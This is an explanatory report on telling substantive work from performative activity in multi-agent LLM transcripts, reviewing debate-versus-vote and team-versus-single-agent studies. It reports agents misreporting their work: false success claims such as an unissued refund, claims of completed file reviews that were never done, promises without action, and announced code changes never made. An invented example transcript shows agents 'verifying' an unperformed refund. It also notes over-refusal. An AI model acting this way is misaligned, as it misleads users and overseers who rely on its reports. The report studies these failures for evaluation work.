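# Telling Substantive Work from Performative Busywork in Multi-Agent LLM Transcripts

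## What counts as work when AI agents talk to each other

A multi-agent system is software in which several AI agents share a task and write messages to one another, usually in ordinary language, while they work on it. Developers use these systems to search the web, write code and handle customer requests, and Anthropic, an AI company, has had a group of agents run a small shop in its offices. Each run leaves a long record of plans, replies, reviews and progress reports. Readers usually want to know whether the agents finished the job and whether their messages to one another helped. The record alone can't settle either question, because a language model can write that a refund has gone through when it hasn't.

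### Agents, tools and transcripts

A large language model takes in text and produces a continuation of it. It cannot cancel an order on its own. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools (run code, send email, edit a database) and act on the results. Developers long disagreed about what "agent" meant. Willison (2025) gathered 211 definitions from people on Twitter and later settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*.

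To make a tool call, a model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a request to cancel order 1182. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another request or a message, and this repeats until a stopping condition is met. A tool call and a sentence about a tool call are both text from the same model, but only the tool call makes the harness do anything, so a model that just writes "I am cancelling the order now" has not cancelled the order.

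An agent team is two or more agents that exchange messages while working on a shared task. In Anthropic's research product, whose design Willison discusses, one agent plans an investigation, then uses tools to create other agents that search in parallel. A transcript is the ordered record of an agent's or a team's messages, tool calls and tool results. The environment state is everything outside the conversation that the agents can change, such as files, database rows, sent emails and calendar entries. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems, uses a flight booking to illustrate the difference between the transcript and the state. The agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

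The transcript below is invented. Three agents must cancel order 1182, refund 40 dollars and email the customer. The coordinator assigns steps and can send email, the operator can cancel orders and issue refunds, and the checker can look up any order or payment.

| No. | Agent | Content of the message | Tool call on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | A plan: cancel the order, refund 40 dollars, have the checker confirm both, email the customer | None |
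| 2 | Operator | Praise for the plan as clear and thorough | None |
| 3 | Operator | A note that the cancellation is under way | Cancel order 1182; result: "cancelled" |
| 4 | Coordinator | Thanks, and a request to move on to the refund | None |
| 5 | Operator | An announcement that 40 dollars have gone back to the customer's card | None |
| 6 | Checker | "Verified", for the cancellation and the refund | None |
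| 7 | Coordinator | A promise to email the customer right away | None |
| 8 | Coordinator | A cheerful summary: order cancelled, money returned, customer informed, splendid teamwork | None |

### Why fluent text is weak evidence

On a quick read, that record looks like the work of a productive team. Part of this impression comes from habits people form in offices, where a detailed plan or a careful status report takes someone an afternoon and is therefore some evidence of effort. A language model can write either in seconds. It can produce praise just as easily, and it can report that a task is done as easily as it can promise to do it.

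One example comes from the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents with their own computers and a shared group chat pursue open-ended goals. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* recounts that when the organisers gave the agents a way to call on humans for physical tasks and asked for ideas, one agent suggested a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes the agents had added time capsules, environmental sensors, QR codes and a schedule across 24 time zones. They called one another's ideas "brilliant", and one began a flowchart for handling the data. The project became too elaborate and collapsed. Kozobarich grants that human organisations also engage in "productivity theater", but says agents add the speed and fluency to produce "the apparatus of work" without grasping its purpose.

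An agent's account of its work comes from the same process as the work itself. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares three records from 5,851 real sessions with coding agents: the agent's stated plan, the log of tool calls, and the final report. The agent writes the plan and the report, while the harness keeps the log. Reports referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model that saw only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Low coverage is not a fault in itself, because a good summary leaves out most of the files that were opened. But the reports also resembled the original plan more closely as the agent's actions departed from it, which is when a reader most needs the report to follow the actions. Coverage was about the same whether or not a developer later had to correct the session, so low coverage did not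 help identify the sessions that needed correction.

An untidy transcript is also weak evidence of failure. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had a language model mark errors in 500 debates where groups of agents ended on the right answer, without telling it the outcomes. It found at least one error in 91.2% of the debates.

### Four questions to put to a transcript

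Substantive work is activity that moves the task towards what was asked, either by a change in the environment or by information that is correct and gets used. Performative activity looks like work to an observer but does not advance the task. To sort one from the other, it helps to break up the vague question "did they do anything?" into four:

- **Effect:** did anything change?
- **Contribution:** did the exchange between agents cause it?
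- **Value:** was it what was wanted?
- **Accuracy of report:** do the agents' claims match what happened?

A yes to one of these questions guarantees very little about the others. For example, an agent can report an effect it did not have, or fail to report progress it made. In a case from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), an airline agent announces a $686 refund that does not appear in the database. Advani calls this false success, meaning that the agent says the task is complete when the environment state shows it is not. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) reports the reverse. It used a public test in which an agent serves a simulated customer, and required each reply to end with a tag naming the stage the task had reached. One run succeeded although both of its mid-task tags indicated that nothing had changed yet. An observer who relied on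 the tags would have wrongly concluded that the agent was making no progress.

A multi-agent system can produce good results even when the agents' conversation contributed nothing to them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop run by an agent named Claudius. In the second phase of the experiment, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and demanded reports. The shop began to make money. But Claudius had also received a newer model, a customer database and an inventory list that showed what each item had cost, and Anthropic thinks the profit may have come in spite of the manager. Without a comparison shop that had the same upgrades but no manager, nobody can say how much of the profit came from the conversation between the two agents.

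An exchange can also have a large effect on the result and make it worse. In some of the 3,211 failed debates that Pitre and colleagues classified, the group had the correct answer, but later discussion led it to abandon that answer.

### Hard cases

Writing a plan changes nothing outside the conversation, but it still counts as work if it changes what agents do later, for instance by keeping two agents from editing the same file at once. If the agents would have taken the same steps in the same order anyway, the plan was idle. The transcript can look identical in both cases, with a plan followed by steps that match it. Steps that depart from the plan don't settle the question either. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who argued four decades ago that plans are resources for action and do not control it, and that people largely reconstruct the appearance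 of plan-following afterwards. On that view, an agent may abandon a plan that served it well. Finding out whether a plan made a difference requires a comparison with runs that lacked it.

The same test applies to documents. Kozobarich reports that agents in the AI Village wrote onboarding guides but did not point new agents to them. The guides may have been accurate, but as long as nobody used them, they were not work in the sense defined above.

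A correct finding that a task is impossible counts as substantive work because the user can act on it. Suppose a user asks an assistant for a reminder tomorrow morning, and the assistant has no means of running again until the user next writes. A reply that explains this and suggests a phone alarm changes nothing in the environment, but it is the best the assistant can do. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) counts such replies as a desirable outcome. Advani uses the term "honest failure" for the broader case in which an agent does not complete the task and admits it. Wrongly declaring a task impossible is also an easy way to avoid it, so *Empty Commitments* scores over-refusal, in which an agent declines something it could have done, as a separate error. Strict written instructions never to promise what had not been scheduled raised over-refusal by 8.8 percentage points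 in the setup where a scheduling tool was available.

A real change that nobody wanted fails on value, however plainly it appears in the database. After Seymour Cash took charge of the shop, discounts fell by about 80%, which looks like the discipline Anthropic had hoped for. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the whole of the revenue where a discount would have given up a part. (What was wanted is not always obvious, either. Anthropic mentions a flight-booking test in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The agent failed the test as written and got the simulated customer a better result.)

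In this report, "performative" describes how an activity relates to the task and doesn't imply that the agent is trying to impress its overseers. An agent's report that a file has no errors may be substantive work if the agent read the file, but it is performative if the agent never opened it, even though the wording is the same and the model's aims may be too. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach in its measure. It defines overclaiming as reporting work in the final response that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do, a definition that "requires no inference about intent".

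In one study, twelve models reviewed sets of files small enough for each model to take in at once. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, even though a single distinctive line from a file was enough to count it as touched. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete. Agents that made this false claim missed defects planted in the files at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. The agent's intent makes no difference to a user who ships the faulty code. Intent does matter for other purposes, such as deciding whether a model is deceptive, but establishing it takes different evidence.

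### From CAMEL to current models

Researchers noticed empty exchanges almost as soon as they let language models talk to each other. In *CAMEL* (2023), Li, Hammoud and colleagues paired two copies of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and let them talk without human help. One played a user who gave instructions, and the other played an assistant who answered with solutions. In the published example, a "stock trader" instructs a "Python programmer" to build a trading bot, and the programmer explains how to install the software libraries. The team generated 25,000 such conversations on everyday tasks and described four recurring problems. Sometimes the assistant started giving the instructions, merely repeated them, or gave what the team called a flake reply, saying "I will..." and then not acting. Some pairs also got stuck in endless loops of thanks and goodbyes. *CAMEL* reports that in some cases the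 agents were aware of the loop and still unable to leave it.

Li and colleagues dealt with this by tightening the rules of the conversation. The prompt required a specific solution every time, the user agent had to output a special marker once it considered the task done, and no conversation could exceed 40 messages. These rules curb the visible symptoms but do not establish that a solution works. The evaluation did not establish this either, because people judged only the text of the answers. They preferred the team's answer in 76.3% of votes, against 10.4% for a single answer from gpt-3.5-turbo. GPT-4, a stronger model, had first condensed the team's conversation into the answer they read, so some of the team's advantage may come from GPT-4's editing.

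Flake replies have since become much rarer in the best models but remain common in small ones. Tang and colleagues sent 293 requests for later action, such as reminders and callbacks, to assistants with no tools. Four small open models (8 to 14 billion parameters) failed in 45.9% of replies, mostly by promising things they had no means of doing and otherwise by claiming to have already done them. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%. The automatic checker flagged somewhat too many replies as failures, and Tang and colleagues estimate that the small models' rate was at least 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged its own replies. Neither caveat comes close to explaining the gap. However, the study tested single assistants answering a user, and in a team a promise has more chances to be passed from one agent to the next as fact.

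Models newer than gpt-3.5-turbo also fell into these loops. In 2025, Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the AI agents Claudius and Seymour Cash had chatted all night, congratulating each other on "eternal transcendence" and a growing list of ultimate achievements. More forceful prompting eventually stopped these exchanges.

A false claim to have reviewed every file is harder to spot than a page of mutual congratulation, because it reads exactly like a true one. Smyth and colleagues caught models making this false claim, including some that the leading laboratories released in 2026. Models have also begun to make the opposite error, reporting finished work as unfinished. When Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, its tags named the stage correctly at every mid-task checkpoint but at only 48.1% of checkpoints after the task was complete. This is after setting aside a formatting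 quirk that hid the tags from their strict parser. Every wrong tag named an earlier stage, so software that relied on the tags would have kept a finished job running.

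## Experiments comparing debate between agents with a simple vote

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and then revise their own. Debate is a convenient place to start studying contribution, meaning whether the exchange between agents caused the result, because every agent commits to an answer before reading the others'. Researchers can count those first answers as votes and check whether the discussion did any better. With small and mid-sized models it mostly hasn't, though there are exceptions, some of which seem to be real gains.

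### How a debate runs

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the version of debate that later experiments build on. The agents are copies of one language model and have no tools, so the transcript contains only answers and arguments. Each copy first answers alone, and the copies often disagree because models choose their words partly at random. The software then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds, and in most later versions the most common answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

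One of their examples is a word problem about a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly finds 595 gems, while the other reaches 225 by guessing. After reading the correct solution, the second agent fixes its count of rubies but gets the emeralds wrong and arrives at 560. After one more exchange, it agrees on 595.

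Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of debate. On arithmetic, one agent alone scored 67.0%, a vote among three agents 69.0%, and the debate 81.8%. On grade-school word problems the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%, and the error margins for the vote and the debate overlap. They also describe cases in which every agent was wrong at first but the group ended on the right answer, which a vote on the first answers could not have produced.

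### Why compare with a vote

Unlike a single agent, a debate collects several answers and lets the agents read them. Collecting several answers helps by itself, because a model's correct answers tend to agree while its mistakes vary. Anyone who compares a debate only with a single agent will therefore credit the discussion with gains that came from asking more than once. In a majority vote, several agents answer independently and the most common answer wins. If a debate starts from the same answers, any improvement over the vote's score comes from the discussion.

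Anyone with a debate transcript and the correct answers can compare the debate with a vote without running anything new, because the transcript already contains the agents' first-round answers. If the two are equally accurate, the vote is preferable because it uses much less computation, since agents don't have to read each other's answers or rewrite their own (the next section covers this coordination overhead).

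### Seven benchmarks and three layouts

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with a simple vote on seven benchmarks. The agents were five copies of the same model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, which are small open models from Alibaba and Meta. Each model was tested in nine kinds of debate, which combined three lengths (2, 3 or 5 rounds) with three layouts. In the decentralised layout, every agent reads every other agent's answer. In the sparse layout, each agent reads only some of them, and in the centralised layout, one agent collects the others' answers and writes the update.

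The benchmarks covered arithmetic, grade-school word problems (GSM8K), two sets of exam questions (professional medicine and formal logic), choosing the most likely continuation of a text (HellaSwag), everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA), and picking which of two replies human annotators had preferred (HH-RLHF). The table gives accuracy in per cent. The debate columns show the best of the nine debates on each benchmark, which makes debate look slightly better than it is, since nobody would know in advance which one to pick. The bottom row shows the highest average for any one kind of debate.

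| Benchmark (questions) | Qwen, one agent | Qwen, best debate | Qwen, vote | Llama, one agent | Llama, best debate | Llama, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (100) | 81.4 | 84.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 85.0 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K (300) | 87.1 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 81.3 | 87.3 |
| Professional medicine (272) | 78.7 | 81.6 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic (126) | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
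| HellaSwag (300) | 78.8 | 81.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (300) | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 75.7 | 78.0 |
| HH-RLHF (300) | 47.7 | 50.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 54.0 | 49.7 |
| Average | 72.05 | 73.77 | 76.91 | 62.03 | 69.90 | 72.42 |

Voting scored higher on average than debate with both models. Extra rounds of debate didn't help. Qwen's decentralised debates fell from 73.77% after two rounds to 70.50% after five. Six of Qwen's nine debates scored lower on average than a single agent.

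Debate beat the vote on some benchmarks. With Qwen, all nine debates won on professional medicine and CommonsenseQA, the three centralised ones won on HellaSwag, and the three decentralised ones won on HH-RLHF. With Llama, debate won on HH-RLHF in the decentralised and sparse layouts, and on formal logic by a single question. Most of these margins are small. Qwen's best debate on CommonsenseQA beat the vote by eight questions out of 300. HH-RLHF offers two choices, so random guessing would score 50%, and both models score close to that. Qwen's win on formal logic may not be real, because a second table in *Debate or Vote* lists the same debate at 52.4%, below the vote.

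The averages also depend heavily on arithmetic. Without it, Qwen's best debate scores 73.4% and the vote 73.2%, while Llama's vote stays about two points ahead. It is therefore fair to conclude from the Qwen results that debate adds nothing to the vote, but the evidence that debate is worse comes largely from one set of 100 sums.

These results seem to contradict those of Du and colleagues, perhaps partly because the two studies extracted answers differently. A program has to find the final answer in each agent's reply, and it can miss a correct one. When Choi and colleagues told their agents to end with the answer in a fixed format, a vote among Qwen agents beat debate on GSM8K by 94.0% to 88.7%. When they instead used the extraction method from the 2023 experiments, debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%. Some of debate's advantage in the earlier experiments may have come from agents writing their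 answers in a form the program could read.

### Why talking can leave accuracy where it was

Choi and colleagues explain the weak results with a mathematical model. Each agent keeps a weight for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's weight divided by the total. The weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about probabilities. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every neighbour that gave that answer, counting itself as a neighbour.

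Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one. Its belief in the right answer, meaning the chance that it gives that answer, is 3/5, or 0.6. It then reads answers from five neighbours with the same belief. On average, three of them are right and two are wrong, so the weights become 6 and 4, and the belief is still 0.6. In any one round, the belief can change by chance. If only two neighbours are right, the weights become 5 and 5 and the belief drops to 0.5. If four are right, it rises to 0.7. Averaged over all possible draws, it stays at exactly 0.6.

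In the general case, with total weight S, belief p and n neighbours whose average belief is also p, the expected new belief is (pS + pn)/(S + n), which equals p. The belief is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is its current value. A gambler's money in a fair game behaves the same way. In the model, agents move towards the right answer in some debates and away from it in others, and the two effects cancel on average.

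Voting does better than this. Five independent agents, each right with probability 0.6, produce a correct majority 68.3% of the time. The theorem doesn't quite settle the comparison, though, because debates usually end in a vote too. If all five agents update once, answer again and then vote, they share one belief, between 0.3 and 0.8 depending on the first answers. Averaged over those cases, the vote is right 66.7% of the time. The round of debate lowers accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points because chance variation in the first answers now affects every agent in the same way.

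The effect reverses on questions where a typical agent is wrong. If the weights start at 2 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, a vote on the first answers is right 31.7% of the time, and a vote after one round of debate is right 33.3% of the time. Voting amplifies the model's tendency toward an answer, even a wrong one, and debate slightly reduces that amplification.

All of this gives the debate more computation than the vote. *PACE* (2026) calculates how the two compare when both use the same number of tokens, the units of text that models read and write. In a three-round debate among five agents, counting the independent first answers as a round, the agents write 15 answers and also read each other's. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, this used about as many tokens as 22 independent answers. In the running example, a vote among 21 independent agents would be right 82.6% of the time.

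*PACE* also gives a formula for how much a debate must improve its agents' accuracy to make up for this. If each agent starts at 60%, the debate must raise each to about 70% if their final answers are uncorrelated, about 76% if the correlation is 0.25, and about 80% if it is 0.5. These figures rest on an approximation for questions with two possible answers, so they give a rough idea of how the required improvement grows with correlation but can't predict a score on a real benchmark.

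### Where the assumptions give way

The theorem assumes that the average belief of an agent's neighbours matches the agent's own. This holds for identical agents that all read each other, but it can fail when each agent reads only some of the others. If four agents sit in a ring and only one gives the right answer, its two neighbours see that answer and the agent opposite doesn't, so their beliefs diverge. This seems to be a minor concern, because when Choi and colleagues tested the sparse layout on formal logic, average accuracy still barely changed from one round to the next.

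Another of the paper's tables reveals a larger problem. It lists the five Qwen agents' average accuracy, before any vote, after each round of decentralised debate. On arithmetic, accuracy goes from 54.0% after the first round to 49.4% after the fifth, which is roughly flat, as the theorem predicts. But the same model answering alone scored 81.4%. Most of the drop came when the agents first read each other's answers, and the theorem doesn't predict that. GSM8K shows a smaller drop, from 87.1% to 77.4%, while Qwen's average on each of the five multiple-choice benchmarks moved by less than two points. One possible cause is the length limit on replies. Each reply could be at most 512 tokens and had to end with the final answer, so an agent that spent its reply discussing other solutions could have run out of room. If so, the vote's large lead on arithmetic is weak evidence about whether discussion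 helps agents reason.

The most important assumption is that agents only count answers, when real agents also read the reasoning behind them. The treasure-chest agent that moved from 225 to 560, an answer nobody had proposed, had adopted one step of the other agent's argument and got the next one wrong. An agent that can tell a good argument from a bad one should tend to move towards the correct answer, and then the fair-game comparison no longer applies. The disagreement is mainly about whether current models can do this reliably.

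To see how much debate could improve, Choi and colleagues tested a variant that used the answer key to freeze any agent that had reached the right answer. Qwen's averages rose to between 82% and 84%, well above the vote. This suggests that agents often find the right answer and then abandon it, as they did in some of the failed debates that Pitre and colleagues classified. However, freezing also locks in lucky guesses, which inflates the scores. The best variant without the key nudged agents towards the previous round's majority. It averaged about 76% in two-round debates, still slightly below the vote.

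### When debate should win

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, prove that under certain conditions, debate beats a vote on the agents' first answers, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. In their model, each answer comes from an underlying understanding of the question, which they call a concept. An agent that reads the others' answers infers which concept probably produced them and updates accordingly.

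The proof depends on several conditions. The true concept must fit the question better than any other concept and lead to correct answers more often. No agent may rule it out from the start, and at least one first answer must clearly reflect it. Once the concept is fixed, the agents' answers must be independent.

The last condition is hard to accept. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if agents copy or refer to one another, which a debate asks them to do. The first two conditions guarantee that the evidence favours the truth, so they assume much of the result. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the two theorems are compatible because they describe different situations. On their account, debate is neutral when identical agents merely pool their answers but helps when at least one answer carries recognisably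 better information. That seems right, but it leaves open how often real debates include such an answer.

Hu and colleagues' experiments favour debate more than Choi and colleagues' do, but they are not decisive. Seven agents judged answers or solved problems over at most ten rounds. Across 22 combinations of model and benchmark, debate beat the vote in 15, lost in 6 and tied in 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model tested, did better with debate on all six of its benchmarks, by 0.8 to 4.1 points. Most of the gains are small compared with the reported standard errors, which are mostly between two and four points. The largest difference favoured the vote. On BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.8% with a vote and 74.0% with debate.

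### Attempts to make debate pay

If plain debate does not, on average, move agents toward the correct answer, one remedy is to bias it in that direction. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (January 2026), using the same two small models. Their plain debates, with five agents and five rounds, lost to the vote in 11 of 16 comparisons. The researchers then made two changes.

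The first was to have each agent attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to its answer. In the mathematical model, more confident answers add more weight. If right answers counted double in the running example, three right and two wrong answers would raise the weights from 3 and 2 to 9 and 4, and the belief from 0.6 to about 0.69. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected belief rises whenever confident answers are more often correct than hesitant ones, which makes the process a submartingale. Models tend to be overconfident, so the team used reinforcement learning to train them to give accurate scores and to take account of the scores they read.

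The second change was to start from more varied answers. The software sampled ten answers and picked five with as many different results as possible. This raised the chance that at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen, and from 74% to 90% for Llama. But it also discarded repeated answers, which a vote relies on. Used alone, the varied start still did worse than the vote in several comparisons.

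With both changes, debate beat the vote on every benchmark for both models, by between 0.2 and 7.1 points. Some of the gain probably comes from two advantages the voters lacked. The debating agents had received extra training with rewards for correct answers, and they could draw on ten first answers, while the vote had five. One control is reassuring, because when the trained agents started from the untrained agents' first answers, they corrected more mistakes than in a plain debate.

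Natural variety between answers seems to matter little to how much debate helps. Across 26,624 debates, the correlation between the variety of the first answers and the gain from debating was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. Assigning roles gave mixed results. When Choi and colleagues told agents to answer as a doctor, a psychologist and so on, debate beat the vote on professional medicine by 84.2% to 82.4%, but with a similar set of roles it lost to the vote on GSM8K by 89.0% to 93.7%.

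Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, ran a cleaner test of whether models can learn to benefit from discussion. During training, the model saw two of its own solutions to a maths problem, often with conflicting answers, and earned a reward if it then answered correctly. The team compared each trained model's debate with a vote by that same model, so that they wouldn't mistake an improvement in its first answers for a benefit of discussion. The table shows the average over four sets of maths problems, with five agents and one round of debate.

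| Model | Vote, ordinary training | Debate, ordinary training | Vote, self-debate training | Debate, self-debate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

Discussion added almost nothing before the special training and up to 4.9 points after it. This is the best evidence here that an exchange between copies of the same model can contribute something real. Still, the gains come mainly from small sets of competition problems. On the largest set, MATH500, the trained 8B model gained 0.2 points from debating and the 4B model lost 1.1. On three competition sets, a vote over 32 answers from the trained 8B model also beat its five-agent debate, though the vote took more compute.

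Over successive rounds, accuracy on the three competition sets rose at first and then declined. Liu and colleagues give two reasons. First, an agent's total weight grows every round, so the same amount of good criticism shifts its belief less and less, and the guaranteed gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Second, the agents read increasingly similar material, and their answers become correlated. By the formula the paper uses, N agents with correlation ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.5, five agents are equivalent to about 1.7.

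In a method from Yoa and colleagues, a lead agent answers alone and consults another agent only if the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer show that it was unsure. On three maths benchmarks, this matched or slightly beat a seven-agent vote while using roughly a sixth to a quarter of the tokens. Discussion may therefore help mainly on a minority of questions, which an average over a whole benchmark would hide. The results of *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) are consistent with this. With the same limit on computation for both methods, debate beat voting only slightly on average, and many individual wins and losses cancelled out.

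### What agreement after a discussion is worth

Much of the agreement at the end of a debate transcript can come from copying, however persuasive it looks. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with seven agents, the number of correct agents varied widely at the start, but within two rounds the agents tended to be either all right or all wrong. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that debate improved on the first vote by about one percentage point with Qwen and Gemma models, while the result for Llama was inconclusive. But the share of questions on which the agents unanimously gave a wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher after debate than when each agent revised its answer alone.

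In a transcript, agreement among three agents is therefore better evidence if they reached it before talking than if they reached it afterwards. Early disagreement is also useful because it shows which questions deserve a second look. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), which studies panels of models that judge whether code is correct, argues that a single round of debate removes this signal. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) tries to use such disagreement, with a classifier that reads debate logs and decides when a minority should overrule the majority.

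### Larger and newer models

Most of these findings come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but Choi and colleagues found roughly the same thing with a few larger ones. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote and the best debate differed by 0.3 points on GSM8K and tied on HellaSwag. With three copies of GPT-4, debate won by less than a point on CommonsenseQA, tied on HellaSwag and lost slightly on the other two benchmarks. The vote already scored 99.7% on arithmetic, so debate had little room to improve on it.

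Yoa and colleagues ran their baselines on two later commercial models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In six comparisons on maths, a seven-agent vote beat a three-agent debate four times, tied once and lost once. The vote used less than half as many tokens as the debate each time. Debate won only on the hardest problems, where GPT-4.1-mini scored 86.4% with debate and 84.7% with the vote. On an easier set, Gemini scored 80.0% with a single agent and 74.8% with debate.

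Stronger models may benefit more from debate, but the evidence doesn't establish a trend. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that models with 30 billion parameters or more generally did better when they had to negotiate a shared conclusion, while 8-billion-parameter models did better with a vote. Gemini's six wins in Hu and colleagues' experiments also suggest that stronger models benefit more, and in the self-debate study the larger models gained more from the special training. With ordinary training, however, larger models in that study benefited less from debate than smaller ones.

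The models named in these comparisons are all far behind the leading models of late 2026. The arithmetic of voting will still apply to newer models, and so will the warning about correlated answers, since copies of a strong model can share a blind spot as easily as copies of a weak one. The finding that discussion adds little is less certain to carry over, because it depends on how well agents judge each other's arguments, and newer models may be much better at that.

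The tasks also limit the findings. Every agent got the same question and information, and a program could count the answers to nearly every question. Choi and colleagues couldn't count matching answers for news summaries, so they compared the best summary from each round, and the scores hardly changed. When a team divides up a job, each agent may know something the others don't, and there is no set of first answers to vote on.

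## Experiments comparing agent teams with a single agent

When agents use tools and divide up a job, researchers compare the team with one agent that does the whole job. Teams do much better on some tasks and much worse on others. Even when a team does better, its messages may not be the reason, because a team usually gets more computation and can work on several things at once.

### Why tools change the comparison

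When a team of agents answers an exam question, the others can outvote one agent's wrong answer. If an agent with tools deletes the wrong file, a vote can't restore it, and every later step starts from the damaged folder.

Agents in a team also have different information about the situation. An agent working alone has everything it did and saw in one record, at least until the record gets too long for the model. In a team, each agent sees its own tool results and learns the rest from messages, which leave things out and can be wrong. Suppose two agents share four planks in Minecraft. One turns two of them into sticks, while the other, which checked the supplies a minute earlier, still plans to build a table that needs all four.

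*CooperBench* (2026), a test of cooperation between coding agents, found that messages reduced conflicts between the agents' edits for several models but did not significantly change how often the agents succeeded. Agents repeated themselves and left questions unanswered. Some announced changes they had not made, which left their teammates planning with false information.

### Six benchmarks and five ways to organise agents

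*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares agent teams with single agents, using the same tools and task prompts throughout. The revised version covers 260 configurations, each combining a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic with one of six benchmarks and one of five architectures (ways of organising the agents).

The experiments compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, several agents work in parallel without exchanging messages, and the software combines their results at the end. In a centralised team, an orchestrator agent hands out work and reviews what comes back. In a decentralised team, all agents message one another in rounds of debate. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the workers exchange some messages directly. Most teams had three workers.

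The table shows how often a single agent succeeded and how much the best and worst teams differed from it. The changes are relative, so +80.8% on financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
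| Workbench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Kim and colleagues attribute this range mainly to whether a task splits into separate parts. In financial analysis, one agent can read the news while another studies company filings. In PlanCraft, each action changes the supplies available for the next one, so agents can divide little of the work. The results for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are less certain because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

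The independent teams help separate the value of having more agents from the value of their messages. On financial analysis, they gained 57% without sending any messages, which is about 70% of the centralised team's gain. Someone reading a centralised team's transcript would see the orchestrator's instructions followed by a good result, and could easily credit the instructions for all of it.

### Measuring coordination

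Kim and colleagues define coordination overhead as the percentage by which a team's turns exceed a single agent's:

overhead = (team's turns − single agent's turns) / single agent's turns × 100%

A turn is one step of a model's reasoning and response. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns and centralised teams averaged 27.7, which is 20.5 more, or an overhead of 285%. The overhead was 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralised teams and 515% for hybrid teams, which averaged 44.3 turns.

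Message density is the number of messages between agents divided by the number of turns. It was 0.39 for centralised teams, 0.41 for decentralised teams and 0.24 for hybrid teams. Multiplying density by the number of turns gives about 11 messages for each type of team. The hybrid teams took many more turns but didn't exchange more messages, so extra talk doesn't explain their high overhead. The extra turns add overhead, but they may contain tool calls, checks or separate parts of the job.

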